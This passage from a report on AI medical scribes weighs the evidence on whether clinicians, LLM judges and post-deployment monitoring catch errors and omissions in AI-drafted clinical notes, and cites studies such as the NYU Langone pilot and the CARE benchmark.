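Anyone who relies on sign-off review assumes that clinicians carry out the review and are good at finding errors. Raka and colleagues concluded in October 2026 that the published evidence supports neither assumption, because studies of scribes in use have mostly measured time and workload. They found no study of whether trainees catch errors in scribe notes or whether the notes they sign are accurate.

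Researchers could test fairly directly whether doctors catch errors by having them hold simulated visits with actors, then planting errors in the draft notes before the doctors review them. Raka and colleagues propose exercises like this for teaching and research. Until someone runs them on a reasonable scale, the best available figures come from related tasks.

*Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* describes an audit of 50 AI drafts that six physicians had used to write discharge notes. The audit found one fabrication, a splint and dressing that nobody had applied. For *CARE* (2026), three clinicians read AI summaries beside the source documents and marked important sentences the summaries had left out. Fox and colleagues also cite a study of radiologists who looked for missing words. Missing words are easier to find than missing facts because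 the surrounding text can reveal the gap.

| Reviewers | What they had to find | Share caught |
|---|---|---|
| 20 physicians (Biro) | Errors in drafted replies to patients | About one-third |
| 3 clinicians (*CARE*) | Omissions, with the source beside the summary | 50.4% |
| 12 radiologists (cited by Fox and colleagues) | Missing words | 61.8% on average, from 42% to 92% |
| 6 physicians (emergency discharge notes) | One fabricated treatment | 5 of the 6 removed it |

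The emergency physicians' result looks good, but it is based on a single error. The physician who left the splint in the note was the least experienced of the six. The audit also found six omissions, most of which were probably minor, since the physicians left out the same item in 58% of their own handwritten notes.

Fox and colleagues regard the 50.4% as an optimistic upper bound for people. Reviewers in *CARE* had the whole source and instructions to look for what was missing, while a doctor between appointments has neither. But the doctor remembers the visit, which could make up for some of the disadvantage.

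*For the record* cites a much more encouraging result, in which human review reduced clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. But those notes came from speech recognition, whose mistakes often produce nonsense, such as the Dutch heart drug that was transcribed as a sentence about having no fun. A language model usually makes its mistakes in fluent medical prose, so doctors may not find them as easily.

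### Less editing and more errors at NYU Langone

When a patient leaves hospital, a doctor writes an account of the stay, known as the hospital course. *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model* (Small, Austrian and colleagues, 2025) studied an AI tool for drafting it at NYU Langone Health in New York. For 100 admissions from December 2023, the researchers compared the hospital course the patient's clinicians had written with one the AI wrote from the same patient's records.

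Ten resident physicians edited the documents without knowing who or what had written them. They had 10 minutes to read each patient's record and 3 minutes to improve each hospital course. On average they changed 31.5% of the AI's text and 44.8% of the clinicians' text. Eight senior physicians then compared the edited versions, also without knowing their origin, and two of them judged each pair.

The senior physicians rated the edited AI versions as more complete and about equally good overall. But in 26% of the 200 comparisons they found fewer false or invented statements in the clinician-written version, and in 9.5% they found fewer in the AI version. They saw no difference in the rest. Most of the differences were slight, and they attributed many of the AI errors to awkward wording or events in the wrong order. Nobody assessed whether the errors could have harmed a patient.

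Small and colleagues call this the first evidence that AI drafts may lead hurried clinicians to make more documentation errors than they do now. Automation bias is one possible explanation. Another is that the AI drafts contained more errors to begin with, and the residents caught the same share of them. Because the senior physicians rated only the edited versions, the study can't show which explanation is right or what share of errors the residents caught.

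The tool also used early models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which could not read a whole admission at once, so it worked from summaries of summaries and often got the order of events wrong. Newer models don't need this workaround. The team acknowledges that the 3-minute limit may have let through more errors than usual. Even so, the pilot shows that a draft can need less editing and still end up with more errors, so light editing is a doubtful sign of quality.

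### Ways to strengthen review

After the pilot, NYU Langone linked every fact in its AI summaries to the clinical note it came from, according to *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’* in Becker's Hospital Review. A scribe could link each sentence of a note to the transcript in the same way. Links should help with fabrications, because an invented lung examination would have no passage to link to, but Small and colleagues did not test this.

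Links to the transcript do not help clinicians find omissions. *Retrieval, not hallucinations, will be the limiting factor* (2026) argues that the only way to find everything missing from a note is to read the full source, which defeats the purpose of a tool meant to save time. The links also cannot reveal a drug name that the speech recognition transcribed incorrectly.

A link may even make a doctor too confident in a sentence they never check. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI advice made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate, and visual explanations of the advice did not remove the effect. That study, too, was about diagnosis, but it is a reason to test links before relying on them.

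**Checklists.** A short list of questions could help with omissions by giving the doctor something to look for. Before signing, the doctor might have to answer these:

- Did the patient mention an allergy or a bad reaction to a drug?
- Did we start, stop or change any drug or dose?
- Which important symptoms did the patient deny?
- Does the note record anything as done that we only planned?

The questions match known scribe errors described earlier, such as missing allergies and plans recorded as completed actions. Several clinicians at Irvine also reported adding negatives that the draft had left out. In the penicillin case, the first question might have reminded the doctor of the patient's swollen throat.

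Doctors can tick a box without thinking, so a checklist that makes them type the patient's allergies is probably better than one that only asks them to confirm that the note is correct. Small and colleagues say that hospitals still need evidence on whether formal confirmation steps and warnings about hallucinations improve notes.

A doctor who reads the draft within minutes, as the system at OLVG would allow, can check the main points and ask about anything uncertain before the patient leaves. Delay may matter more with a scribe than with handwritten notes, because people remember information better when they produce it than when they only read it. AHRQ warns that clinicians who rely on scribes may recall their patients less well as a result.

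Doctors can realistically review notes straight after the visit only if their schedule allows time for it. They are less likely to review carefully if the clinic fills all the time an AI scribe saves with extra appointments. Protecting time for review is sensible, but the evidence for it is indirect. It comes from research on memory and workload that doesn't measure how many more errors a clinic's doctors would catch with two extra minutes per note.

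**Writing first, then reading the draft.** Doctors might also be less swayed by a faulty draft if they formed their own account before seeing it. *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe* (Talwalkar et al., 2026) tested this sequence with medical students at Yale. All 104 first-year students interviewed and examined an actor, then wrote a note without the scribe, Abridge. Forty-seven of them volunteered to read a note that Abridge had produced from a recording of the same encounter and then revise their own. Trained raters scored ten parts of each note without knowing which version they were reading.

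The scores for nine of the ten parts hardly changed. In the tenth, the chief complaint (the brief statement of why the patient came), the number of students with a fully acceptable entry fell from 21 to 16, probably because some copied the AI's shorter wording. The raters required this section to give the duration of the symptoms for full marks, but only 8 of the 47 AI notes did. More than half the students noticed that the AI note left out important details, yet some still made their own notes worse.

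The results are weak evidence that writing first protects a student's judgement. The study had no group that started from the AI draft, so it could not test whether those students would have done worse. The students also had up to 48 hours for each note, much longer than working doctors have.

Writing a full note first would also use up most of the time that a scribe saves. The doctor could more quickly jot down any allergies, drug changes and the plan before opening the draft. This might have been enough in the penicillin case, if the doctor had written down the reaction while still remembering it. This shorter version would need its own trial.

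Raka and colleagues reviewed public information from the 25 US medical schools with the most federal research funding and found no curriculum that explicitly covered AI scribes. They suggest having trainees search for planted errors, say how confident they are that they found them all, and then see how many they missed. Doctors rarely get that kind of feedback in routine practice. This training might work better than general teaching about AI, which did not protect the doctors in Qazi's trial, but it is untested.

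**Warnings about particular outputs.** A second randomised trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested whether warnings could make doctors more sceptical when they needed to be. In the trial, 72 physicians with AI training diagnosed six cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations, three of which contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test, as well as a rating and a red, amber or green light for each recommendation.

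The physicians who saw the warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9), so the benefit is probably real but could be small. Like Qazi's trial, this one tested diagnosis, not note review. A coloured light beside a sentence would not reveal facts missing from the note, and a green light on a faulty sentence could also make a doctor less careful. Three other language models produced the ratings, so such warnings are only as good as one model's ability to judge another's work.

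## Can a second AI model check the notes?

An LLM judge is a language model that looks for errors in a note that another model wrote. In the simplest version, software gives the judge the transcript and the draft note, with an instruction such as "Decide whether the transcript supports everything in the note." The judge returns a yes-or-no verdict or a score. The hospital decides which results flag a note, such as any score of 7 or below, and somebody rereads the flagged notes.

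Hospitals and vendors want LLM judges because nobody can check every note by hand. At ten minutes a note, a clinician could check about 50 a day. The simplest judge that Fox and colleagues tested cost $0.004 a note, so a hospital could afford to run one on every draft before the doctor signs it. Software also doesn't get tired. Whether a judge protects patients depends on which errors it finds and how many good notes it flags.

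### Good at wrong statements, poor at missing facts

In August 2026, Fox and colleagues released a benchmark of 500 pairs of notes, each made up of a clean note and a copy with one known error. Because the reference notes in public test sets are unreliable, the team had models list the facts in each transcript and repaired the notes to match. They then deleted, added or altered one fact to create the flawed copy. Only 71 of 126 attempted deletions passed a check by other models. The rest failed mostly because the fact survived elsewhere in the note or the text no longer read naturally.

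The team tested eight judge designs, which combined three choices. The judge checked accuracy alone or both accuracy and completeness, answered with a verdict or a score from 0 to 10, and answered once or eight times.

They measured paired discrimination, which is how often a judge scores the flawed note below the clean version. Suppose a judge scores ten pairs and gives the flawed note a lower score in four, the same score in five and a higher score in one. Each of the five ties counts as half, so the result is (4 + 2.5) / 10 = 0.65. Guessing would give about 0.5, and a perfect judge would get 1.

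The eight designs scored 0.79 to 0.94 on errors that added or altered content, but only 0.50 (no better than chance) to 0.63 on omissions.

In practice, a hospital has only one version of each note, which makes the task harder. The most sensitive design flagged 42% of the notes with omissions, but it also flagged 32% of the clean notes. None of the eight designs reliably found omissions at a false-alarm rate of 10% or less.

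Wrong statements are also harder to catch when there is no correct version of the same text to compare against. On 300 medical texts that physicians had labelled for a different test set, one of the strongest designs caught 51% of the errors while flagging 10% of the correct texts. The judge had no transcripts to check those texts against, so it might do better on a scribe's notes.

These results come from a GPT-family judge. When the team reran two of the designs with a Gemini model, the gap in detection between wrong statements and omissions remained. But one of the designs caught about 20% of the notes with omissions at a 2% false-alarm rate, so the choice of model matters.

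### Why an omission is hard to find

An AI judge can check a fabricated lung examination by searching the transcript for anything that supports it. When the note omits an allergy, there is no statement to check, so the judge first has to work out what the note should contain.

The same weakness appears outside medicine. Fox and colleagues cite AbsenceBench, a test in which language models compared an original document with an edited copy. The models found most insertions, but their scores were 56.9% lower on average for deletions.

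Changing the instructions, combining eight answers and letting an optimisation program rewrite the prompt did not solve the problem. They mostly made the judge flag more notes of both kinds, or fewer of both. Letting one design reason at greater length raised its omission score from 0.57 to 0.67. This was a real improvement, but the design still did far worse on omissions than on wrong statements.

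The judge that Composo, the team's company, uses commercially had been told that omissions are not errors. Replacing this with an instruction to report important omissions improved detection a little, from 16% to 26%, and false alarms stayed at 12%. A hospital should therefore ask whether its vendor's checker looks for omissions.

### Checking one fact at a time

Detection improved when Fox and colleagues replaced the open question with a series of specific ones. Their fact-by-fact pipeline works like this:

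1. A model reads only the transcript and lists the medically important facts, about 39 per visit.
2. Another model removes duplicates and unsupported items, and grades how serious it would be to leave out each remaining fact.
3. The judge looks for each fact in the note and labels it as fully recorded, partly recorded or absent.
4. The software flags the note if any critical fact is absent.

In the penicillin case, the list should include the patient's throat swelling, and the judge would only have to check whether the note records it.

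The last step matters because one missing fact among 38 barely changes an average. Flagging any missing critical fact caught 2.7 times as many omissions as averaging the same verdicts, at the same false-alarm rate.

The optimisation program had meanwhile produced a single prompt that tells the judge to list the facts and check them in one go. This prompt worked once the team gave the model enough room to follow the procedure. Two separate methods arrived at the same procedure, which is some evidence that the procedure itself helps. The software flags any note that scores below 10 out of 10.

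| | Fact-by-fact pipeline | Single prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Notes with an omission that it flags | 24.6% | 36.9% |
| Notes with a critical omission that it flags | 39.7% | 58.9% |
| Clean notes that it flags | 2.7% | 6.2% |
| Reported cost per note | $0.45 | $0.046 |
| What the clinician sees | The missing fact and its severity | A score below 10 |

The single prompt catches more and costs less, but it gives only a score, so the clinician has to reread the whole note. With a flag from the pipeline, the clinician might only need to check for a penicillin allergy, which takes seconds.

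The pipeline is poor at finding fabrications, because an invented examination doesn't remove any fact from the note. A hospital using it would also need a judge that checks accuracy.

Both methods usually miss the omission when a note lacks the main statement of a fact but mentions the fact elsewhere. The pipeline flagged none of 57 such notes and the single prompt flagged 4. These omissions are less dangerous because a careful reader can still find the fact. But it is usually under a different heading, so a prescriber who reads only "Allergies" could miss a reaction mentioned under "History".

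Fox, the physician on the team, reviewed ten notes on which the pipeline and the best ordinary judge disagreed. Without knowing which had given which verdict, Fox sided with the pipeline all ten times. This supports the method, although replication by outsiders would be stronger evidence.

### What the flags would mean for 1,000 notes

Suppose a clinic runs a checker on 1,000 notes, of which 150 contain an omission. That is close to the 15.4% that Fox and colleagues found in their census of three scribes. With the single prompt's rates:

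- caught: 150 × 0.369 ≈ 55
- missed: 150 − 55 = 95
- clean notes flagged: 850 × 0.062 ≈ 53

| Result for 1,000 notes | Fact-by-fact pipeline | Single prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Omissions caught | 37 | 55 |
| Omissions missed | 113 | 95 |
| Clean notes flagged | 23 | 53 |
| Share of flagged notes with an omission | 62% | 51% |
| Share of unflagged notes with an omission | 12% | 11% |

About half of the single prompt's flags are false alarms, which is probably tolerable if each takes a minute to resolve. The last row is more worrying, because 11% of the notes that pass the check still have an omission, compared with 15% of all notes before it. A doctor would therefore be wrong to treat an unflagged note as safe.

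The checker's benefit therefore depends on what doctors do with the notes it doesn't flag. Suppose doctors miss two-thirds of omissions when they review notes without the checker, leaving 100 of the 150 uncorrected. If they correct all 55 flagged omissions and review the other notes as carefully as before, about 63 remain. If they correct the flagged omissions but stop reading unflagged notes, 95 remain, only five fewer than without the checker.

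These rates come from a benchmark of notes with one planted error each, so they do not transfer directly to live notes. Fox and colleagues ran both methods on 261 notes from their census, all written by commercial scribes from simulated visits. The single prompt flagged 85% of the notes with a verified omission, but also 44% of those with no error found in the census. The pipeline flagged 52% and 22%, respectively. At the single prompt's rates, the clinic in the example would have to reread about 376 supposedly clean notes.

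Scribes' notes leave out more than the benchmark's clean notes do, so some of these false alarms may be real omissions that the census missed. A lower threshold for the single prompt reduced the figures to 32% and 5%, but the team chose that threshold on the same notes, so the result looks somewhat better than it would on new ones. At the original threshold, the false-alarm rate ranged from 30% to 71% across the three scribes. A hospital would need to set the threshold on notes from its own scribe and probably reset it after updates.

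### More favourable results

Other researchers report much better performance, usually on an easier task or with more human work. *VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025) checks summaries of hospital stays against the patient's other records. It splits a summary into short claims, retrieves relevant passages from the record and has a language model decide whether they support each claim. It agreed with the clinicians' consensus on up to 92.7% of claims, while the highest agreement between clinicians was 88.5%.

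This is good evidence that a model can check written claims about as well as a clinician. But the system checks only what the summary contains, so it cannot detect an omission. Overall agreement can also hide missed errors when most claims are true. If 95 of 100 claims were correct, a checker that approved all 100 would be right 95% of the time but miss all five errors.

A checker can also reject true statements because its source is incomplete. *MIMIC-III-Ext-VeriFact-BHC* (2026), the project's dataset of 13,070 labelled statements, reports that doctors' own summaries contained more unsupported information than the AI's. The doctors had talked to colleagues and patients and seen notes that were not in the dataset. Similarly, a checker with only a transcript might flag a rash that the doctor saw and added to the note.

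*Beyond Literal Summarization* (2026) is by the vendor team, mentioned earlier, whose hallucination rate fell when it stopped counting reasonable inferences. It argues that penalising such inferences would suppress the reasoning that makes notes useful. But the doctor may need a flag when a scribe infers something the doctor never said.

Models can be good at detecting omissions when people tell them which facts to look for. In *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* (2025), clinicians chose the key facts for each hospital case, and several language models voted on whether a summary contained them. The models' agreement with a panel of seven physicians, measured by kappa, was 0.81, compared with 0.67 for a single expert. This fits the finding that specific questions work better than open ones. But a clinician has to choose the facts for each case, so the method suits a test set better than thousands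 of daily notes.

*CARE*, from a team led by Suhana Bedi at Stanford, finds most omissions without such a list, but it raises many more flags. A judge scores each sentence of the source for its importance and for whether the summary covers it. The software then shows the reviewer the sentences that seem both important and missing. The team sets the cut-offs using documents with known errors, aiming to leave no more than 15% of a document's omissions unflagged on average.

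For conversations between doctors and patients, this method found 89% of omissions by showing the reviewer about 15 of the 52 sentences in a typical transcript. For two sets of long hospital records, it had to show more than 60% of the source. So a hospital can catch most omissions if its clinicians are willing to read that much.

The team also tested whether CARE helps clinicians. Without it, three clinicians found 50.4% of omissions. With it, 79.0% of omissions were either flagged on the screen or marked by the clinician, and reviews took no longer. However, the clinicians themselves marked only 60.3%, an improvement that could be due to chance. In an automated check, their edits removed similar shares of omissions with and without CARE. The tool showed clinicians more omissions, but the study does not show that it led to better summaries.

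### Errors that the scribe and the checker share

Most of these checkers treat the source as correct, so they miss transcription errors such as the misheard drug names described earlier. They may also flag a doctor's correction. If the speech recognition transcribes a patient's "two hours" as "two days" and the doctor fixes the note, the corrected note no longer matches the transcript.

That transcription error comes from *Beyond WER* (2026), in which Jiang, Guo and colleagues added background noise to 272 simulated consultations. In another example, a patient said they don't see a larger circular rash, but the software dropped the "don't", so the transcript recorded the rash as present. Mild, steady noise increased the share of words transcribed wrongly by only 0.71 percentage points, but about doubled the share of unsafe outputs, from 13.6% to 27%. Another language model judged which outputs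 were unsafe, using reference facts that physicians had checked.

Jiang and colleagues also tried a checker that removes safety-related statements unless it can find an exact quotation for them in the transcript. Under the loudest steady noise, this lowered the share of unsafe outputs from 40% to 33%. The limited improvement makes sense, because a misheard sentence is already in the transcript, where the checker can find it and accept it as support.

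Fact-by-fact checking has the same problem because the list of facts comes from the transcript. When Fox and colleagues first extracted facts from recordings of 57 mock consultations, 19 of the lists still had serious problems after one round of correction, partly because the model stated garbled speech as definite fact. Better instructions reduced the number to 4.

Such failures probably don't affect all patients equally. *Evaluating Ambient Clinical Scribes in India* (2026) cites research arguing that transcription errors disproportionately affect people with speech disorders or non-native accents. A checker that relies on the transcript would then protect these patients least, even though they are the most exposed to transcription errors.

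The scribe and the checker may also make the same errors because they use similar models. The *CARE* team used GPT-5 to label the errors for calibration and the smaller GPT-5-mini as the judge, and warns that the two may make the same mistakes. When the team deliberately made the labels wrong where the judge was wrong, the share of documents with an unflagged hallucination rose to 27% in one dataset, above the 15% target. A checker from a different company might reduce this overlap but would not correct a faulty transcript.

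A check that uses information beyond the transcript can catch some of these errors. *Objectify, Don't Delete* (2026) turns clinicians' complaints about AI notes into narrow automated checks. One compares the patient's sex in the note with the chart, so it would catch a man described as a woman even if the transcript contained the same error. A hospital could also run the recording through a second speech recogniser and flag any disagreement about drugs, doses or the word "not", but it would need to test how often both recognisers make the same mistake.

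Language models can recognise dangerous transcription errors if they have a correct transcript for comparison. In *WER is Unaware*, Ellis, Joselowitz and colleagues (2025) gave a language model the correct transcript of patients' statements alongside the one being checked, and asked how much the differences would change a clinician's understanding. The model's rating matched the clinicians' agreed rating in 90% of 50 test cases. People had to produce the correct transcripts, so a hospital could check a sample of recordings this way but not every visit, and it would have to do so before deleting the audio.

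## What does monitoring after deployment detect?

Monitoring has to detect the errors that testing, sign-off review and automated checkers miss, and show when any of those safeguards gets worse. A hospital can audit a sample of notes, track how much clinicians edit them, collect clinicians' ratings and comments, and follow up incident reports and patient complaints. All of these except audits depend on somebody noticing an error during ordinary work. A drop in edits, reports and complaints can therefore mean either that the AI scribe made fewer errors or that people noticed fewer of them.

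### Audits of sampled notes

In an audit, reviewers compare a random sample of signed notes with recordings of the visits to see how many errors reach the record. If they also have the AI's original drafts, they can work out what share of the errors the clinicians missed, a figure that none of the other signals provides. For example, if the drafts contain 30 serious errors and the signed versions still contain 18 of them, the clinicians missed 60%.

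Auditors overlook omissions too, and a recording doesn't show them what the doctor saw. Without a recording, they can only judge whether a note is clear and consistent. The note in the penicillin case would pass that check because it contained no sign of an allergy.

NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* advises hospitals to audit notes continually and to collect and analyse their own monitoring data instead of relying on the manufacturer's. This takes a lot of work because serious errors are uncommon, so a small sample contains very few of them.

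Suppose serious errors affect 2% of signed notes and a software update raises this to 4%. To compare the periods before and after the update, a hospital needs roughly this many audited notes in each:

notes per period ≈ 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is the old error rate and p₂ the new one. The 7.85 comes from two conventional choices. The audit should have an 80% chance of detecting a real change of this size (80% power), and only a 5% chance of a false alarm if nothing has changed (5% significance). For a rise from 2% to 4%, the formula gives

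7.85 × (0.0196 + 0.0384) / 0.0004 ≈ 1,140

At ten minutes a note, each period would take 190 hours of a reviewer's time.

| Change in the serious error rate | Notes to audit in each period |
|---|---|
| 2% to 10% | about 135 |
| 2% to 4% | about 1,140 |
| 2% to 3% | about 3,820 |
| 0.2% to 0.4% | about 11,700 |

The lower an AI scribe's error rate, the more notes a hospital has to audit to detect a doubling in that rate. Detecting a rise from 0.2% to 0.4% takes about ten times as many notes as detecting a rise from 2% to 4%.

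A hospital that audits 50 notes a month would take almost two years to reach 1,140. Until then, its monthly results would not reliably show whether the rate of serious errors had doubled. It would expect one note with a serious error in a month at the normal rate and two at the doubled rate. But by chance, about 26% of months at the normal rate would have two or more such notes, and 40% of months at the doubled rate would have one or none.

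Auditors' mistakes make a rise in serious errors even harder to detect. If auditors find only half the serious errors, a rise from 2% to 4% looks like a rise from 1% to 2%, and the hospital must audit about 2,300 notes per period to detect it.

Small audits are more useful when a hospital knows where to look. If telephone visits make up 5% of all visits and an update affects only those, the rate of serious errors in telephone notes would have to jump to 42% for the overall rate to double from 2% to 4%. A sample of 20 telephone notes would then contain about eight with a serious error, where before it would usually have contained none. The hazards that a hospital listed before testing can reasonably guide which visits it samples. But it still needs some random audits, because an update can cause unexpected problems.

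### The share of text that clinicians edit

Software can compare every draft with the signed note, so edit rates need not rely on small samples. At the University of California, Davis, the scribe's vendor counted the words that physicians added, replaced or deleted, and divided the total by the number of words in the final note. Taylor and colleagues report that the median was 9.0%, and that physicians left 14.9% of drafts unchanged. Individual physicians' averages ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%.

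The measure counts changed words, regardless of how dangerous the error was. Changing "Continue tacrolimus" to "Stop tacrolimus" in a 300-word note is an edit of 0.3%, while rewriting a harmless paragraph might be 20%. The pilot's ear, nose and throat specialists gave full marks for safety to all 26 drafts they rated. Yet in the 21 notes with edit data, they changed a median of 34.4% of the words, about four times the rate in family practice. Most of those changes were presumably to style or to suit their preferences about detail. The two sets of notes may not overlap, and only three of these specialists took part, but heavy editing clearly doesn't always mean that a draft had serious errors.

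A fall in editing over time is even harder to interpret, because it can mean that the drafts have improved or that clinicians are reading them less carefully. The table illustrates both possibilities with invented numbers for 1,000 notes.

| | Serious errors in drafts | Corrected by clinicians | Left in signed notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the fall | 20 | 12 | 8 |
| After, if the drafts improved | 10 | 6 | 4 |
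| After, if review weakened | 20 | 6 | 14 |

Corrections fall by half in both cases, but the number of serious errors in the record also halves in one and nearly doubles in the other. A hospital that saw only the corrections might take either result as an improvement.

Taylor and colleagues propose tracking heavily edited and unedited notes as an early sign that physicians' vigilance is changing. They were also studying how well the vendor's edit figures match physicians' ratings. These are sensible uses of the data, as long as the hospital treats a change as a reason to investigate. A brief follow-up visit may produce a draft that needs no edits, so an unedited note does not prove that nobody read it.

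The timing of a change can also help explain it. If every clinician's edits drop on the same day, the most likely cause is a software update. If one doctor's edits fall over several months while colleagues' stay level, that doctor has probably become less careful or adjusted to the scribe's style. The hospital would have to audit some of the doctor's drafts and signed notes to find out which.

Tracking how much clinicians edit the AI drafts also requires data on those edits. Because of technical problems, the Davis vendor could supply edit figures for only 960 of the pilot's 7,545 notes, and had none for three of the specialties. A hospital that stores the drafts itself can compare them with the final notes without the vendor.

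### Ratings and written feedback

Star ratings measure how satisfied clinicians are with a draft, so a doctor who overlooks a missing allergy may well give the draft five stars. The ratings are quick to give, however. For low-risk tools, Joyce, Economou and Silcox (2026), in *AI Safety in Health Systems*, suggest an even simpler thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, which can provide early warning of strange output.

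An average rating also hides rare, serious errors. Suppose an update adds a serious error to 2% of drafts, and every affected doctor notices and gives one star instead of five. The average falls by only 0.08 of a star. A hospital would do better to count the one-star ratings and read the drafts that received them.

Specific questions give more useful answers. The Davis survey asked about particular kinds of error and took physicians a median of 38 seconds to fill in. But most physicians did not complete all 20 surveys despite regular reminders, so even a short form may be too much to expect after every visit.

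Written comments can describe errors that nobody thought to ask about. In *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes*, Dai, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied comments that physicians at a large US hospital system submitted in the app of their scribe, Abridge. The data covered 50,123 visits between June 2024 and October 2025. The team used software to group the comments by subject, then checked the groups by hand. They removed 77 comments unrelated to safety and regrouped the remaining 390.

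The largest group, 72 of the 390 comments (18.5%), concerned medication. Physicians reported misspelled drug names, wrong doses and instructions without enough detail for a patient to reduce a drug gradually. Another 37 comments (9.5%) were about statements credited to the wrong person, confusion about who was in the room, or incorrect past diagnoses. Physicians also reported missing discussions of the risks and benefits of surgery. Nearly a quarter of all comments concerned wording, names or formatting rather than danger.

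These comments are good evidence that such errors occur with real patients, which simulated visits cannot show. They don't reliably indicate how often the errors occur, because physicians commented on only 467 visits (0.93%), and 415 of the 470 physicians never commented. If serious errors were as common as in the Davis pilot, more than 2,600 of the 50,123 drafts would have contained one, several times the number of comments of any kind. As Dai and colleagues point out, physicians may correct an error without reporting it.

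The few clinicians who comment shape the results. One physician submitted 151 of the 467 comments. The second-largest group of comments, with 67, was about sleep medicine and seems to exist mostly because one sleep specialist commented often. A hospital that ranked problems by number of comments might conclude that the scribe was especially bad at sleep medicine, when other specialists may not have reported their problems.

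Software that sorts comments can also miss safety warnings. In the team's first attempt, the software put 148 of the 467 comments into a miscellaneous group, although many of those 148 clearly described safety problems. A hospital that receives only a few hundred comments in 16 months could have a person read them all.

Feedback is most useful when somebody investigates it, because an average rating doesn't show what caused a complaint. *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (2026) describes how the team behind a scribe called Hyperscribe handled 107 comments from clinicians over about three months in late 2025. The team linked each comment to an investigation and recorded the outcome. Some comments led to a repair, such as a new instruction telling the model to distinguish past from current medication orders. In other cases the scribe had worked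 as designed and the clinician had expected something else. One complaint was that data from different patients had been mixed up, and the team had not found the cause.

### Incident reports

Incident reports are supposed to record errors that harmed a patient or could have. In August 2026 ECRI, a patient safety non-profit, extended its Problem Reporting Network to cover AI. The network has collected reports of faulty medical devices since 1972. Health workers can now use it to report a suspected AI error, free and in confidence, even if somebody caught the error before it reached a patient. ECRI investigates each report, tells the sender what it found, and warns manufacturers, hospitals and regulators if it identifies a hazard.

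A shared system like this could reveal patterns that no single hospital would see. If a scribe confuses the same two drugs once a month at each of 30 hospitals, each hospital may treat the error as a one-off, while ECRI could receive 30 similar reports. This only works if people recognise the errors and take the time to report them.

ECRI's survey suggests that many people don't recognise AI errors. ECRI asked 124 people, mostly hospital staff responsible for quality, safety or compliance, whether they had come across an AI output in the past year that they believed was wrong or misleading. Thirty-one percent said yes, 34% said no and 35% were unsure. Nine percent said an AI error had reached a patient or affected a decision about care. The survey covered all kinds of AI, so the 9% is not specific to scribes, although respondents encountered scribes more than any other AI tool.

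People in Britain report few of the errors that AI scribes make. Patients and health workers can report suspected safety problems to the UK medicines and devices regulator through the Yellow Card scheme. The scheme received only five reports about AI voice tools in the year to the beginning of May 2026, some of them about lost files or consent, according to the British health care magazine HSJ (2026). Yet in the 2025 survey of general practitioners in *Ambient AI in primary care*, 45 of the 141 who used a scribe said that it made errors often or always, and 20 described errors with significant or critical implications.

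Some of that gap is legitimate, because a doctor who corrects a misspelled name has no reason to tell a national regulator. But the reporting route was also poor. When HSJ searched the Yellow Card website for the 23 scribe suppliers registered with NHS England, it found only three. The regulator added the other 20 after HSJ asked about them. England's health safety investigator, HSSIB, also warns that routes for reporting AI incidents may not be mature enough to reveal new risks. The warning appears in *The use of Ambient Voice Technology in hospitals*, which announces an investigation due to finish in summer 2027.

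The number of reported incidents can also rise while care is getting safer. Duke Health in North Carolina has added an AI flag to its ordinary safety report form, according to Joyce and colleagues, and a clinician with AI expertise joins the review of any flagged event. This will probably increase the number of AI incidents on record, because staff who used to report only "wrong dose in note" can now report that an AI scribe was involved. Another hospital may have no AI incidents on record because its form has no place to note AI involvement.

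Even a good reporting form only helps if the reporter suspects the AI scribe, and the staff treating the allergic reaction in the penicillin case would have little reason to. A label in each note saying that AI drafted it would at least prompt them to consider whether the scribe had made an error.

### Patients who read their own records

Patients who read their notes can catch errors that health professionals have missed. *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (July 2026), by the official patient watchdog Healthwatch England, draws on a poll of 4,039 adults and 44 written accounts from the public. Several people had found such errors. One found a wrong diagnosis in a summary and eventually got it corrected, after being told that it was "a typo".

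The Next Web's *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* relates more cases, which emerged in August from a Guardian story about the watchdog's warnings. One patient's test result read "null demyelination", meaning no sign of a type of nerve damage that occurs in multiple sclerosis. The scribe dropped "null", so the patient was wrongly told that they had it. Digital Trends' *UK health advocates warn AI transcription tools could put patients at risk* adds that the result came from an MRI scan. A test of the scribe that counted medical terms would have scored this as a success, because the scribe captured "demyelination" correctly.

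Another scribe replaced a prescribed drug with a similarly named one. A third left out a consultant's instruction to get a repeat prescription for migraine medication, and a fourth recorded advice to continue taking Prozac, which the doctor had neither prescribed nor discussed. A patient who has never taken Prozac will spot that error at once, but a wrong diagnosis can be harder to recognise, and the person who found the "typo" was a health care professional.

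Patients who read their records closely and complain are not typical. Errors are more likely to go unreported in the notes of people who are very ill, can't read English or have no online access. Some of these people's notes may also contain more errors. One person with a communication disability told Healthwatch England that the AI-generated notes did not match what they remembered or had meant to say.

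Patients also can't report an error as a scribe's if they don't know a scribe was used. Of the 2,795 people in the poll who had an appointment in the past year, nearly 90% were not aware of a scribe being used, although many of their clinicians presumably weren't using one.

The 44 accounts came from people who chose to respond, so they cannot be used to estimate an error rate. Healthwatch England considers it unclear whether scribes make more or fewer errors than clinicians do, and one patient reported that a clinic letter was more accurate than earlier ones. A clinic could easily improve this kind of monitoring by sending each patient the note within a day or two, saying that AI drafted it, and asking whether the allergies, medicines and plan are right. The woman in the penicillin case would then have had nearly six weeks to notice the gap.

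### Deleted recordings

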